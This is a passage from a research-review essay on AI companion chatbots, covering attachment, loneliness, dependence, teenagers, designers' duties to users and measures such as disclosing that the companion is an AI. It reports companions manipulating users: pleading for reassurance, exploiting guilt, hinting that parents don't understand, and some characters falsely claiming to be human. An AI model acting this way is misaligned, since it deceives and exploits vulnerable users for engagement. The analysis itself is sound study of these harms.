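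Next, users begin to confide in the companion. Kirk and colleagues told some participants to discuss personal matters and others to discuss British politics. Compared with political conversations, personal ones raised people's reliance on the AI by 9 points and their willingness to share private information by 7, and both gaps widened over the month. A chatbot can encourage users to confide by seeming to confide in return. In Fang's trial, the text chatbot disclosed about as much as its users did.

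A chatbot's memory had little effect on attachment in a month-long study by Kirk and colleagues, who gave only some participants a model that could see their earlier chats. Participants clearly noticed the difference. However, the warm versions seemed personalised even without a memory. A month may be too short to test this, since a companion that remembers three years of someone's life would be harder to replace.

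Confiding leads to attachment partly because users feel heard. De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, had 1,381 people chat for 15 minutes with one of three chatbots built on the same language model. One was a caring companion, one was a formal assistant, and one could help only with grammar, arithmetic and converting units. On a 100-point scale of feeling heard, the companion scored 71, the assistant 25 and the basic chatbot 12. Loneliness fell by 9 points with the companion, by 2 with the assistant and not at all with the basic chatbot. Feeling heard accounted for more of the companion's advantage in reducing loneliness than the chatbot's skill at conversation did.

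Constant availability then allows a habit to form. De Freitas describes interviews with 14 Replika users who talked to the app every day. Some kept it open while they worked, and others used it at lunch or before bed. But availability alone doesn't create a habit. Guingrich and Graziano paid people to use either Replika or word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. Four weeks after the payments stopped, 62% of the word-game players who replied said they had kept playing, compared with 22% of the Replika users who had kept chatting. People who choose to download a companion app are presumably more likely to keep using it than people assigned to one by researchers.

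In the last step, the user comes to feel responsible for the companion because it expresses needs, as the Tamagotchi did. Unlike a celebrity, who can't ask a particular fan for help, a companion can tell a particular user that it is lonely. De Freitas thinks this makes leaving doubly hard, because the user gives up a source of comfort and also abandons someone who seems to need them. This would explain why some people stay with a companion they no longer much enjoy. In *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of harms in relationships with AI companions, some users wondered whether they had adequately returned the AI's care.

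On De Freitas's account, a sense of responsibility for the companion keeps people away from their friends. If so, users who feel guiltier about leaving the companion should withdraw more from their friends, even when they get the same comfort from it as other users. Nobody seems to have tested this.

### Short-term relief from loneliness

The best evidence in favour of companion apps comes from De Freitas and colleagues' experiments on loneliness. In one of them, people rated their loneliness before and after a 15-minute activity:

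| Activity | People | Loneliness before (0 to 100) | Loneliness after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talking to an AI companion | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 |
| Talking to a chatbot they believed was human | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 |
| Talking to another participant | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| Watching YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 |
| Doing nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 |

The companion helped about as much as another person did, and the change in the YouTube group was not statistically significant. The groups were small, partly because about half the recruits failed a comprehension check, but the results held when the researchers added back most of those who failed. The other person was a stranger from a crowdworking site, so the experiment doesn't show that a companion is as good as a friend.

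In the experiment, people who knew they were talking to a machine felt less lonely afterwards. Relative to how much the scores varied, their loneliness fell nearly as much as it did among those who took the machine for a human. So a companion can apparently comfort people without deceiving them into thinking it is human, though some may still have thought that it cared.

In a second experiment, which lasted a week, people who talked to the companion for 15 minutes a day felt less lonely after each session, by about 6 points on average. But loneliness fell at least as fast over the week in a group that only answered the questions. The companion therefore seems to have relieved loneliness for a while without reducing it from one day to the next. De Freitas now describes the benefit as "acute rather than durable relief".

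Relief can still be worth something when it doesn't fix the underlying problem. Young adults interviewed for *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026) described one AI partner that calmed an interviewee during a breakdown before an exam, and another that helped someone in treatment keep taking their medication. But other people might help more. De Freitas describes a study in which texting a randomly chosen human peer every day reduced loneliness more than texting a supportive chatbot. The human pairs had met briefly beforehand, which may have given them an advantage.

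### Measuring dependence

Fang and colleagues measured emotional dependence with a questionnaire called the ADS-9, scored from 1 to 5. It covers how much people feel they need the chatbot and how distressed they are without it. They separately measured problematic use, which is compulsive use that damages someone's health or social life. Either can occur without the other. A widow may depend on ten minutes with her companion each evening and never talk for longer, while a bored student may open the app forty times a day and feel nothing for the character in it.

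After a week of use, the average score for dependence was 1.45, close to the bottom of the scale. A few people could still have been severely dependent, even with an average that low. The researchers didn't measure dependence before that week, so they couldn't tell how much of it formed during the week.

People may not notice or admit their own dependence, so Kirk and colleagues added a test of behaviour. At the end of the study, participants could spend a little more time saying goodbye to their AI, and 44% did. They had reported much more sadness at the end of conversations than the others (66 points against 36). The odds of saying goodbye were twice as high after a month of conversations as after a single one, so politeness probably doesn't explain all of it. But goodbyes were also fairly common with the coldest version, and nearly 16% of the people who said goodbye to it felt worse afterwards.

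### What a month with a chatbot does

The month-long trials found neither the harm critics fear nor the benefit companies advertise. Guingrich and Graziano detected no overall difference between Replika users and word-game players in loneliness, social health or relationships with family and friends. Halfway through, the Replika users wanted company more than the word-game players did, which is no evidence that the app had satisfied their need for it, but this difference had disappeared by the end. Because only 155 people finished the study, it could have missed a modest effect.

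Kirk and colleagues' much larger trial also found that people who used warm and cold versions of the chatbot had about the same emotional and social health. The estimates were precise enough to make an average difference of more than a tenth of a standard deviation unlikely. People who had discussed personal matters ended the month in slightly worse emotional health than those who had discussed politics.

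Their more worrying result suggests that people may have come to want the warm versions more while liking them less, as can happen in addiction. In the first session, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, and by the twentieth the gap had shrunk to 4. Meanwhile, their sadness at the end of conversations grew. But most of that growth came in the final week, when they were about to lose access, and people can be sad to lose something without being addicted to it.

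The researchers also classified each participant by how wanting and liking had changed. By the end, 23% wanted the AI more while liking it less, which the researchers call a sign of dependency forming. Random ups and downs would put some people in this group whatever they talked to, so the comparison between versions is more informative. About one more person showed the pattern for every 23 who got a warm version instead of a cold one, or for every 11 when they also discussed personal matters instead of politics. "Dependency" is a strong word for feeling somewhat sadder when a ten-minute chat ends. But because the researchers assigned the versions at random, this is better evidence that design causes attachment than any survey of existing users could provide.

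### Why heavy use and loneliness go together

Fang and colleagues found that people who used ChatGPT more each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. A companion paper by researchers from OpenAI and MIT, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), reports that the changes were clearest among the heaviest users.

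The researchers randomly assigned whether people typed or talked and what they talked about, but participants chose how much time to spend beyond the required five minutes. At least three explanations therefore fit the finding: using ChatGPT may make people lonelier, lonely people may use it more, or something else may cause both. Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, which helps with the second explanation but doesn't account for events during the study. Someone whose marriage broke up in the second week might well talk to ChatGPT for longer and end the month lonelier, even if using it had only helped her.

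Average loneliness fell slightly over the month, but this is weak evidence that chatbots helped, because every group used one. The trial also included few people who would count as heavy users of a companion app. Participants used the chatbot for about 5 minutes a day on average, and the maximum was 28 minutes.

Phang and colleagues studied heavier use by running automated classifiers over more than 3 million real ChatGPT conversations. Even among about 6,000 people who used the voice mode unusually heavily, most rarely or never showed most of the emotional signs the researchers looked for, such as seeking support or expressing affection. A small group showed them in more than half of their conversations, and an average over all users would hide whatever is happening to that group.

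Following people for longer can show whether chatbot use or loneliness comes first. Folk and Dunn surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries over a year for *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026). When they measured loneliness with a single question about emotional isolation, increased chatbot use predicted increased loneliness. When they used a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but using chatbots didn't predict feeling less connected. Folk and Dunn urge caution because the analysis was exploratory. Another reason for caution is that the result depended on the measure they used.

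Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who used it intensively at the start tended to still do so a year later, and intensive users in the second survey spent less time with others in person and reported lower wellbeing. The researchers interpret this as displacement, in which time with the companion replaces time with people. But they measured in-person contact only in the second survey, at the same time as later chatbot use and wellbeing, so the same pattern would appear if people lost touch with friends first and then turned to Character.AI. The effect was also small. People one standard deviation higher on initial use scored about 0.03 standard deviations lower on wellbeing through this pathway.

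News coverage tends to leave out these difficulties. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) describes research in which people with few social contacts who sought emotional support from companions had lower wellbeing. We would expect this result even if companions had no effect, because unhappy and isolated people have the most reason to look for support.

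There seems to be good evidence that loneliness leads people to chatbots. Chatbots could plausibly also make people lonelier, particularly heavy users, but the evidence for this is much weaker. Researchers could test it by recruiting heavy users who want to cut down for a trial, then helping half of them straight away and the other half three months later.

### When a companion changes or disappears

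In 2023 Replika's operator removed erotic role-play from the app, and many users felt that their companion had become someone else. De Freitas describes research comparing Reddit posts from before and after the change. Afterwards, users expressed more sadness, used more language that suggested poor mental health, and wrote that their companion's personality was gone. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4 with GPT-5, ChatGPT users also complained, but fewer of them wrote as if they had lost someone. With both products, people who had described the chatbot as a partner were the most likely to long for the earlier version.

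People who post on Reddit after an unpopular update are rarely happy with it, so the posts can't show how common such grief was. In a separate survey, active Replika users expected to mourn their companion more than a favourite app, car, voice assistant or game character, but less than a beloved pet. What they would actually feel may differ.

Far more people lost their companions in the summer of 2026, when ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent withdrew their companion apps because of a new Chinese rule, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *China switched off millions of AI boyfriends overnight*. Li Linlin cried for days after losing her AI boyfriend, according to ABC News' *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (2026). Sixth Tone's *China’s Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026) reports that other users spoke of an "emotional void".

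The rule bans services that lead to emotional dependence, but it hurt people who were already dependent. It may still do good overall if it keeps many others from becoming dependent, though nobody can know that yet. The news stories naturally feature users who are grieving. Other users may not have minded, and some may have been relieved to be free of a habit.

Grief of this kind shows that people were attached, but not that the attachment was bad for them. People who mourn a dog for months weren't wrong to have one. Unlike a dog, though, a companion chatbot has an operator that can change or remove it at any time. According to attachment theory, people whose source of comfort is unreliable can become anxious and seek more reassurance. If so, a company that keeps altering its companions may make users both more dependent and less happy.

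### Teenagers and people in crisis

The trials described above studied adults, so they provide little evidence about teenagers. De Freitas cites a 2025 survey of 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17, of whom 72% had used an AI companion at least once and 13% used one daily. A third had chosen a companion over a real person for a conversation about something important or serious, and 31% found such conversations at least as satisfying as talking to friends. Some of this may be harmless or even useful, since 18% used companions to practise social skills. De Freitas thinks that adolescents may be especially susceptible to a companion that seems to need them, because their sensitivity to other people develops faster than their impulse control.

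Kirk and colleagues note that the deaths of some young users have led to lawsuits, amid concern that AI models prioritize continued engagement over safety. These cases deserve to be taken seriously, but a lawsuit contains one side's allegations. Even a careful investigation may not establish what would have happened to a distressed young person if they had never used a chatbot.

In one study that De Freitas cites, however, 3% of Replika users said the app had helped prevent them from taking their own lives. Their claim is also hard to verify, since no one can observe what they would have done without the app. Audits have meanwhile found that companion apps often respond inappropriately when users mention depression, anxiety or thoughts of self-harm.

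Both kinds of report could be true, and the trials would have missed either. Something that happens to one user in 10,000 would most likely not occur in a trial with 981 participants, but it would happen to 2,000 users of an app with 20 million. A company therefore can't conclude from the absence of an average effect that its product is safe for someone in crisis.

### How much is too much

Hours of use are a poor measure of overinvolvement. A housebound man who talks to his companion for three hours every evening may be better off for it, while a student who talks for forty minutes may be missing the only lunch break she could spend with classmates. These three signs are more informative:

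1. Distress: the companion often makes the user anxious, guilty or unhappy, even while it is available.
2. Displacement: the user gives up people, sleep, work or study that they still care about.
3. Loss of control: the user has repeatedly tried to cut down and failed.

*From Reliance to Overreliance* found that treating the AI as a genuine companion was the behaviour that most often occurred together with harm, usually negative emotions. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) cites research suggesting that heavy, dependent use can displace human contact, particularly for people who already have little support.

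The obvious objection is that falling in love would also count as harmful by these signs. A woman with a new boyfriend may be miserable when he doesn't text, neglect her friends, and keep checking her phone after resolving to stop. Serious hobbies would count too. Mountaineers frighten their families and miss birthdays, and many keep climbing after promising to give it up.

One reply is that a boyfriend gives something back. He can drive her to hospital, introduce her to his friends and tell her to ring her mother, whereas a companion chatbot takes up time she would spend with people and adds no one to her life. This difference is real, but it doesn't distinguish her from the mountaineer, since a mountain can't do these things either. The reply also undervalues what some users say they get from their companions.

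A better reply is to ask whether the user would want to carry on like this when calm and aware of how the app works. Most people in love and most mountaineers would. The woman who turned down a job because she thought her companion would be lonely probably wouldn't, once she understood that nobody was waiting for her. Someone who has deleted and reinstalled the app five times probably wouldn't either.

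Using a companion can change users' answers about whether they want one. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, a month with a warm version made people keener to seek AI companionship in future, but a single conversation didn't. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), which also draws on a 28-day trial of ChatGPT, reports that emotional support from AI changed people's preferences even when they hadn't chosen it. We accept that love changes people's preferences before they decide to marry, but a company may have tuned the companion to produce the change. It would therefore help to ask users again after a few weeks without the app, when they may find it easier to say whether they miss the companion or only the routine.

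Used this way, the criteria will still rightly classify some love affairs and some mountaineering as harmful, because people do wreck their lives over both. Many users whom outsiders find pathetic will not count as harmfully attached. The hardest case is someone who shows all three signs, has taken the break, and still wants to go back. Measuring attachment cannot settle whether a company may restrain that person for their own good, because that is a question about paternalism.

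## Why designers may owe users protection

Most people think pub owners owe something to the regulars they make money from. A pub owner shouldn't sell another drink to a man who can barely stand, but doesn't have to ask whether he would be happier at home. Operators of companion apps also make money from regular users. What they owe a user who is becoming overinvolved depends on why they owe users anything, and there are four main answers to that question.

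### Foreseeable harm

Anyone who sells a product should take reasonable care that it doesn't hurt its users. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) applies this principle to companion chatbots, arguing that designers should reduce foreseeable harms while still pursuing real benefits.

Some harm is easy to foresee because so many people use these products. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an OpenAI estimate that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of possibly heightened emotional attachment to it. With around 800 million users, that is about 1.2 million people. Attachment isn't harm, and most of them may be fine, but a company with this many such users has reason to check whether some are being harmed.

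Borenstein and Arkin argue in *Robots, Ethics, and Intimacy* that whoever builds robots that people might love has an obligation to prevent the harm those robots could do. They take no position on whether anyone should build them, but expect demand to produce them anyway. In practice, they mostly want researchers to study the effects before the robots become common. One possible effect is that people who are used to a robot partner that never leaves them might lose patience with human partners.

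This conditional argument is useful because both people who wish companion apps didn't exist and people who love them can accept it. The argument doesn't excuse building the apps. A man who insists on driving home drunk ought at least to drive slowly, but he still shouldn't drive. Engineers sometimes defend a contentious technology by saying that someone else would build it anyway, and Borenstein and Arkin note that critics see this defense as a way for designers to escape blame.

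The month-long chatbot trials found little harm to the average user. So for now, foreseeable harm is a better reason for companies to investigate than to restrict anyone.

### Exploiting a weakness

A company that knowingly uses someone's weakness against them does wrong whether or not it leaves them worse off. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), users describe companions that said they needed the user, called the relationship irreplaceable and made their love depend on how much the user put into it. One companion constantly asked a woman to reassure it of her love. When another user's parents didn't support her going to a concert, her companion told her they might not understand how precious such fulfilment was to her.

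Many of these messages appeal to people's wish to look after anyone who seems to need it. A companion can comfort a user without sounding needy, and De Freitas suggests designers can keep features that support secure attachment, such as constant availability and empathic replies. An operator exploits its users if it knows this and keeps the pleading because it lengthens conversations.

The case against exploitation doesn't depend on better trials, but it supports only a duty to stop pressuring users. It doesn't require an operator to help a user who has become overinvolved with a companion that never pressured them.

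### Trust and the fiduciary proposal

Doctors, lawyers and trustees are fiduciaries, meaning the law requires them to put the interests of their patients, clients or beneficiaries first. TeachPrivacy's *AI Companies Should Have Information Fiduciary Duties* quotes the law professor Nita Farahany, who points out that ChatGPT, unlike your doctor, has no such duty to you. In 2026, several writers proposed changing this.

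Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, argues that AI agents take on an adviser's duties when companies design them to behave like human advisers. Under these duties, a chatbot whose company has taken money from payday lenders would have to disclose this or decline to answer when a user asks about small-business loans. Erickson responds to the objection that people don't expect loyalty from tools by arguing that the duty can fall on the company, and that ordinary tools don't build relationships with their owners or advise them on every part of life.

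*AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (Lange, 2026) gives a fuller account of where the duty comes from. The company must control things that matter to the user and must have undertaken, openly or by implication, to act in the user's interest, and the user must reasonably rely on this. Control alone isn't enough, since employers have it without being their employees' fiduciaries. Lange thinks that a companion app's developer gives this undertaking through the app's design, because the companion expresses constancy and concern, and that small print can't cancel it. Marks (2026), in *AI Fiduciaries and the Law*, agrees about the small print. He would have courts look at how a company markets and designs a system, how the system presents itself, and how people actually rely on it.

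Lange sets out four duties:

- **Loyalty:** the company must not sacrifice users' interests to its own.
- **Care:** it must make informed decisions, which includes looking for harms that users can't see for themselves.
- **Good faith:** it may change the product only for purposes that fit the relationship users signed up to.
- **Candour:** it must tell users what they need to know to protect themselves, including about later changes.

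A company can breach these duties without harming anyone. A trustee who invests the trust's money in a venture she profits from does wrong even if the venture succeeds, because her own interest influenced the decision. By the same reasoning, a company that lets its interest in keeping subscribers shape a companion chatbot's replies breaches its duties to them even if they are happy with the service.

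The comparison with doctors works best for agents that give advice. The purpose of a doctor's job is the patient's health, so one can ask whether the doctor served it. Marks thinks an earlier proposal to make digital platforms fiduciaries failed partly because platforms lack such a purpose, and companionship may not have one either. Friends don't always have to put each other first. But one can recognise self-dealing without knowing exactly what a friendship is for. Someone who learns that a friend secretly earned a commission on every hour they spent together has reason to feel cheated, even if they enjoyed the time.

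Family law may be a closer model. In Columbia University's *The Law of Attachment*, the law professor Clare Huntington says that companies that build for trust "inherit duties of care". Family law protects people from abuse in intimate relationships, especially unequal ones. Applying it to companion chatbots would mean considering whether users can leave and whether anyone is coercing them. An operator can let users leave and refrain from coercing them without deciding what is best for each user.

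Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intimacy*, argue that those who profit from the reliance of less powerful people owe them more in return. They want an open-ended duty of care, because dependence can build up over months of messages that each look harmless. But a company can't be sure in advance what such a duty requires.

### What makes a relationship with an AI acceptable

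Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024), in *The Code That Binds Us*, start from relationships between people and ask what makes them appropriate. They arrive at four values, which they treat as a minimum:

| Value | What it asks of a relationship | How a companion could fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit | Its burdens shouldn't consistently outweigh its benefits | It gives dangerous advice, which the user trusts |
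| Flourishing | It leaves people room to become who they want to be | It always agrees, so the user gets used to never hearing no |
| Autonomy | People act on their own motives, informed and free from coercion | It uses the user's affection to obtain private information |
| Care | The stronger party attends to the other's needs | The company withdraws a service that people depend on |

A companion chatbot can endanger a user's autonomy more than most friendships do. A person who takes advantage of a friend risks the friend's anger and loss of respect, but those risks don't deter a program without feelings.

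Their example of a failure of care involves practical dependence. A visually impaired man turns down a programme that would help him get around the city because his AI assistant already does this. If the company then discontinues the assistant, he has neither. *We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents* (Gabriel, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) adds that users should control how intense the relationship becomes, and that it should complement their human relationships rather than replace them.

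These are good criteria for judging a relationship, but they don't show that a company owes anyone a good one. A publisher doesn't wrong readers by selling them novels that fail to improve them. Manzini and colleagues accept that not everyone wants an assistant for self-improvement, and that some people may choose an AI precisely because it isn't human. The criteria are most useful for working out what a company's duty to look after users involves, once something else, such as an invitation to trust, has created that duty.

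### Who owes what to a teenager

Suppose a man writes a character called Kit, an older brother who "always has time for you", and publishes it on a companion platform. The platform uses another firm's language model. Nora, who is 15, starts by complaining to Kit about homework. Six months later she confides in hardly anyone else and has stopped having lunch with her friends.

Lange argues that a firm's duties to users depend on what it controls. A firm that decides how a model is trained owes users loyalty in those decisions, and a firm that monitors and revises the product owes them care and good faith. Firms that share control share these duties. Marks places responsibility on the deployer, the company that provides the system to a vulnerable user.

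On either view, the platform's operator owes Nora a great deal, probably more than anyone else does. It decides who may join and which characters to recommend, and it makes money when she stays. It is also best placed to notice that a 15-year-old is talking to one character for three hours every night. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a paper on teenagers' overreliance on companions, describes how subscriptions, memory limits and model changes can turn emotional attachment into technical and economic dependence. The operator sets most of those conditions.

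The model's developer may know nothing about Nora, but it knows more about the model. If its training taught the model to flatter people, Kit will probably flatter Nora, and thousands of other characters will flatter their users. The developer should therefore test how the model behaves as a long-term companion, tell its customers what it finds, and stop supplying operators that ignore serious problems. It can't cut anyone off if it has released the model for download, and Lange leaves open who owes what when users run such models themselves.

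Kit's creator is responsible for what he wrote. He deserves little blame if he only made Kit kind and attentive, though he would deserve more if he had told Kit to discourage users from seeing their friends. But he may be unable to read the conversations or to tell that children talk to Kit, and he could easily have been 15 himself. The operator therefore can't hand its duties to him by letting him publish Kit.

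Nora's parents can see things that no company can, for example that she no longer mentions her friends. They should ask her about it and may have to set limits. But they can't see how the app works, and their job is harder if the companion hints that parents don't understand. Her school should also pay attention if she withdraws from her classmates. If the school had assigned her the app, it would have had to check that the app was suitable, because she couldn't easily have refused to use it.

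Nora can learn to use the app more sensibly, and adults can reasonably expect her to try, but they owe her just as much protection if she fails.

One party's responsibility doesn't reduce another's. If a parent leaves a small child alone at a swimming pool and the lifeguard is asleep, neither can claim to be only half at fault. Nora's family should still be able to go to the operator first, because they can't tell whether Kit's worst replies came from the model, the platform's instructions or the character's description.

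But the operator has to watch Nora to notice that she is in trouble, and she may have told Kit her secrets because she thought nobody else would hear them. Lange admits that a duty to know about harm gives companies more power over their users. A company may choose a design that hides some harm to protect privacy, but not to avoid finding out about the harm.

### Paternalism towards adults

Now suppose the user is Nora's aunt, who is 45. Many people would say that how she spends her evenings is none of the company's business.

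This objection applies when the operator limits something she knowingly wants, such as a fourth hour of conversation. It doesn't apply to much of what the operator owes her, because those duties restrict only the company. A ban on guilt appeals doesn't stop her from doing anything, and neither does telling her how the app makes money.

The fiduciary proposal limits how far operators may override users' wishes for their own good. Lange imagines a developer that decides users would be better off with an assistant that resists their requests more often. It announces the change, gives its reasons and expects people to use the product less. Lange still considers this a breach of good faith, even if the developer is right about what is good for users, because users never authorised it to impose that view. The objection does not apply to changes that the law requires or that prevent abuse. Erickson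 similarly thinks an agent could give someone information about vaping while warning them of the risks.

Fraser and colleagues warn against treating users as if they were ill. The research they cite doesn't support the stereotype of users as socially deficient.

The companion may have produced the aunt's wish to continue, but a company that has shaped her wishes is a poor judge of which are really hers. Lange suggests that independent reviewers could check such judgments. If she has taken a break, understands how the app works and still wants to go back, the operator should let her return, without pressing her to stay.

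The objection is hardest to answer when an operator changes the product for everyone. If it makes every companion less affectionate to protect a few users, all the others lose some of that affection too, though most of them were probably in no danger. The operator could instead let users choose how affectionate their companion is, but those most at risk may well choose the most affectionate version.

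### When there is nothing better

Advice to see friends more often doesn't help someone who has none. One participant in *From Reliance to Overreliance* was sad to be venting to an AI because "it feels like I have no one else". Borenstein and Arkin mention people who find it hard to form bonds because of shyness, disability or bad experiences and might prefer a robot.

This is a strong argument against taking companions away from such people or making the companions too cautious to comfort anyone, but not against protecting these people. Their lack of alternatives gives designers more reason to protect them, just as the owner of a village's only well has more reason to keep the water clean.

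The more serious danger is that a duty to protect lonely people makes them unprofitable to serve. A company that fears lawsuits over its most vulnerable users may turn them away. According to Columbia University, Character.AI announced in 2025 that it would bar people under 18 from its chatbots. That may have been right for children, but a similar ban on depressed adults could take away the only companionship some of them have.

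A company that has let people rely on it can't meet its duty to them by cutting them off. Manzini and colleagues say that developers who discontinue a service should take steps to limit the harm to its users. Fraser and colleagues want companies to introduce restrictions gradually and with adequate notice. They say companion providers have so far failed to do this. Neither proposal would stop a company from refusing new customers it considers risky, so some lonely people might still go without the service.

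### Loyalty and revenue

The fiduciary proposal resembles an earlier one by the law professor Jack Balkin, who argued that companies such as Facebook should be "information fiduciaries" for their users. Khan and Pozen (2019), in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, feared that this would make people complacent about the companies' power. They also saw a conflict of loyalties, because directors already owe duties to their company's shareholders, and what is good for users is often bad for shareholders. Facebook has little economic incentive to put its users first, they wrote, as long as only advertisers pay.

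In *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries*, Tuch replies that American corporate law doesn't let directors increase profits by breaking the company's legal obligations. If the law made a company owe loyalty to its users, the directors would have to make sure it complied. Tuch adds that a company's self-interest may be why users need a fiduciary's protection.

This seems right about the directors' duties, but it doesn't remove the company's incentive to do as little as it can get away with. That incentive is also harder to isolate than in other professions. A financial adviser's commission is separate from the advice, whereas an AI company may train the model itself to keep people engaged. Lange would require a company to eliminate conflicts of interest where it can, and otherwise to keep them from influencing decisions that affect users. A company that could do neither would have to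 stop the conflicted activity.

That could be expensive, but a company can be loyal to its users and still make a profit. Many users of companion apps pay for them directly, unlike Facebook's users. A company that charges a flat fee earns nothing extra when the aunt uses the app for a fourth hour, and it has to pay for the computing. It still wants her to renew, but people also renew subscriptions that do them good. If a company can't survive without exploiting its users' guilt, the fault lies in its business rather than in the duty of loyalty.

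### Children, adults in crisis and other adults

Operators owe children the most protection, because children are still learning how relationships work and can't accept risks on the same terms as adults. Nora's wish to continue, even with her parents' permission, isn't enough to release the operator from this duty. The operator should protect her from overinvolvement even if Kit never exploits her, and an operator that can't do so shouldn't offer her such a companion. Operators also can't assume that children will stay away, since most American teenagers have tried an AI companion.

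Operators owe most adults mainly restraint and honesty. They should not exploit users or hide important changes from them, and they should make it easy to leave. They should also look for patterns of harm and offer help to anyone who seems to be struggling, but that person is free to refuse it.

Fraser and colleagues stress that vulnerability depends on circumstances, so an adult who needs no special protection one month may need a good deal the next. Someone in a crisis may be temporarily unable to judge what they need. An operator may then go against their stated wishes, for example by moving them from romantic role-play towards human help.

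Less contact isn't always safer. If a man tells his companion chatbot at three in the morning that he wants to die, ending the conversation to prevent dependence would abandon him. The parents of Adam Raine, a high school student who took his own life after long conversations with ChatGPT, are suing OpenAI. According to Columbia University, they allege that the company told the model to "never end the conversation" when users discussed self-harm. Continuing such a conversation can be right, but only if the chatbot uses it to get the person to someone who can help.

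Once the crisis has passed, the operator no longer has a reason to override the user's wishes. An adult who wants to return to an affectionate character the following month has as much right to do so as Nora's aunt does.

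## Design measures against overinvolvement

An operator that accepts a duty to protect users like Nora and her aunt still has to find measures that work. The easiest is to tell them that the companion is a machine, but they almost certainly know that already.

### Telling users that it is a machine

Disclosing that an agent is an AI can affect how close people feel to it when they first meet it. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) reports two randomised studies in which 492 people had text conversations designed to make strangers feel close quickly. People had written some of the replies in advance, and a language model had written the others. In emotional conversations, the model's replies created more closeness than the human ones, but only when participants believed a human had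 written them. The model's advantage seems to have come from revealing more about "itself".

A much smaller experiment suggests the same thing. According to PsyPost's *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human*, 22 adults talked to two chatbots that used the same language and confided more in the one researchers had introduced as human.

These participants were talking to strangers. Someone who has talked to a companion chatbot every night for a year has long since taken into account that it is a machine, so a reminder will probably change little. Disclosure is still worth insisting on, because some users do think they are talking to a person, and nobody can sensibly agree to a relationship without knowing who or what it is with.

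Some companion apps don't meet even this standard. In *The Ticker Tape*, Phillips records how characters on five apps answered in November 2026 when asked whether they were human. On Character.AI, a time traveller said yes, and Oscar Wilde called himself "quite human". A Kindroid character said it was born human and bled. A Nomi character answered "I definitely think I'm human", and one on Nastia claimed to be "fully flesh and blood". Another Nastia character admitted that it was "not quite human", and Pi said plainly that it was an AI.

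A handful of single exchanges can't show how often this happens. Some of the characters were also playing a part, and few people who open a chat with an Oscar Wilde character expect to talk to the real Wilde. The Nastia character is harder to excuse, because the user had asked, apparently at the start, "can you tell me if you are human?" It claimed to be flesh and blood, then joked that the user must have been talking to "some sketchy characters lately".

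An app can't always tell whether a user is sincerely asking if it is human or writing a line in a story. But an unnecessary honest answer only interrupts the story briefly, while a false one may leave the user thinking they have met a person. The operator could also put the honest answer in a note beneath the reply, which would let Wilde stay in character.

### Repeating the reminder

Some laws now require companions to repeat the disclosure at intervals. Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study health and technology, argued in an opinion paper in February 2026 that this could be useless or even harmful. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* sets out their reasons:

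1. People in relationships with chatbots already know what they are talking to, and become attached anyway.
2. People confide in a chatbot partly because it isn't human and so won't judge them or gossip. Confiding deepens attachment, so a reminder might strengthen it.
3. Many users take comfort from a companion and are also sad that it is artificial. Reminding isolated people of this may make them feel more alone. In the worst case, someone might want to die in order to "join" the companion, a wish that one young person expressed in a final message before dying by suicide.

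The first reason is the best supported, and it is enough to show that reminders won't do much for most attached users. The second is more speculative. The 22 adults in the small experiment confided less in the chatbot they knew was a chatbot, and reminding people of what they already know doesn't give them a new reason to confide. The third is plausible and serious, although the final message doesn't show that a reminder played any part in that death.

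Campos-Castillo says in an interview that there is no clear evidence that reminding people a chatbot isn't human stops them from forming attachments, and calls for research on the wording and timing of reminders (Higley, 2026, *How to signal chatbots aren't human*). The evidence that reminders cause distress is also indirect. An operator could test for both effects by randomly assigning existing users to receive hourly reminders, a single notice or nothing new, then comparing their attachment and distress a month later. The operator would need to watch closely for users upset by the reminders.

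Brosnahan and Lipińska (2026), in *Speaking to No One*, offer a philosophical explanation of why true disclaimers can fail. In their sample exchange, a user tells a chatbot that it seems to understand them better than anyone. The chatbot denies understanding things as people do, but keeps responding warmly. The user decides that it must be "limited" in what it may say, and takes the denial as evidence of a hidden self. The paper is mainly about rare delusions, but ordinary users get the same mixed message from a companion that says it has no feelings and then promises always to be there.

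A reminder may be more useful if it contains something users don't know or have lost sight of. For example, "This character doesn't run while you're away" addresses the guilt a user may feel about going out. This reminder will also do more good when the user is deciding whether to cancel a trip than at a fixed hour, but the chatbot should delay it if the user is in despair.

### Not claiming feelings or needs

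Operators could avoid the mixed message by removing chatbots' claims to have feelings. Brosnahan and Lipińska cite the philosopher Thomas Fuchs as arguing that designers should forbid phrases such as "I care" and "I love". Like Donath, they doubt that this would be enough, because even "I think" suggests a mind. In one of their examples, a chatbot explained a calculation error by saying it had been "lazy and overconfident", even though the conversation had not been about feelings.

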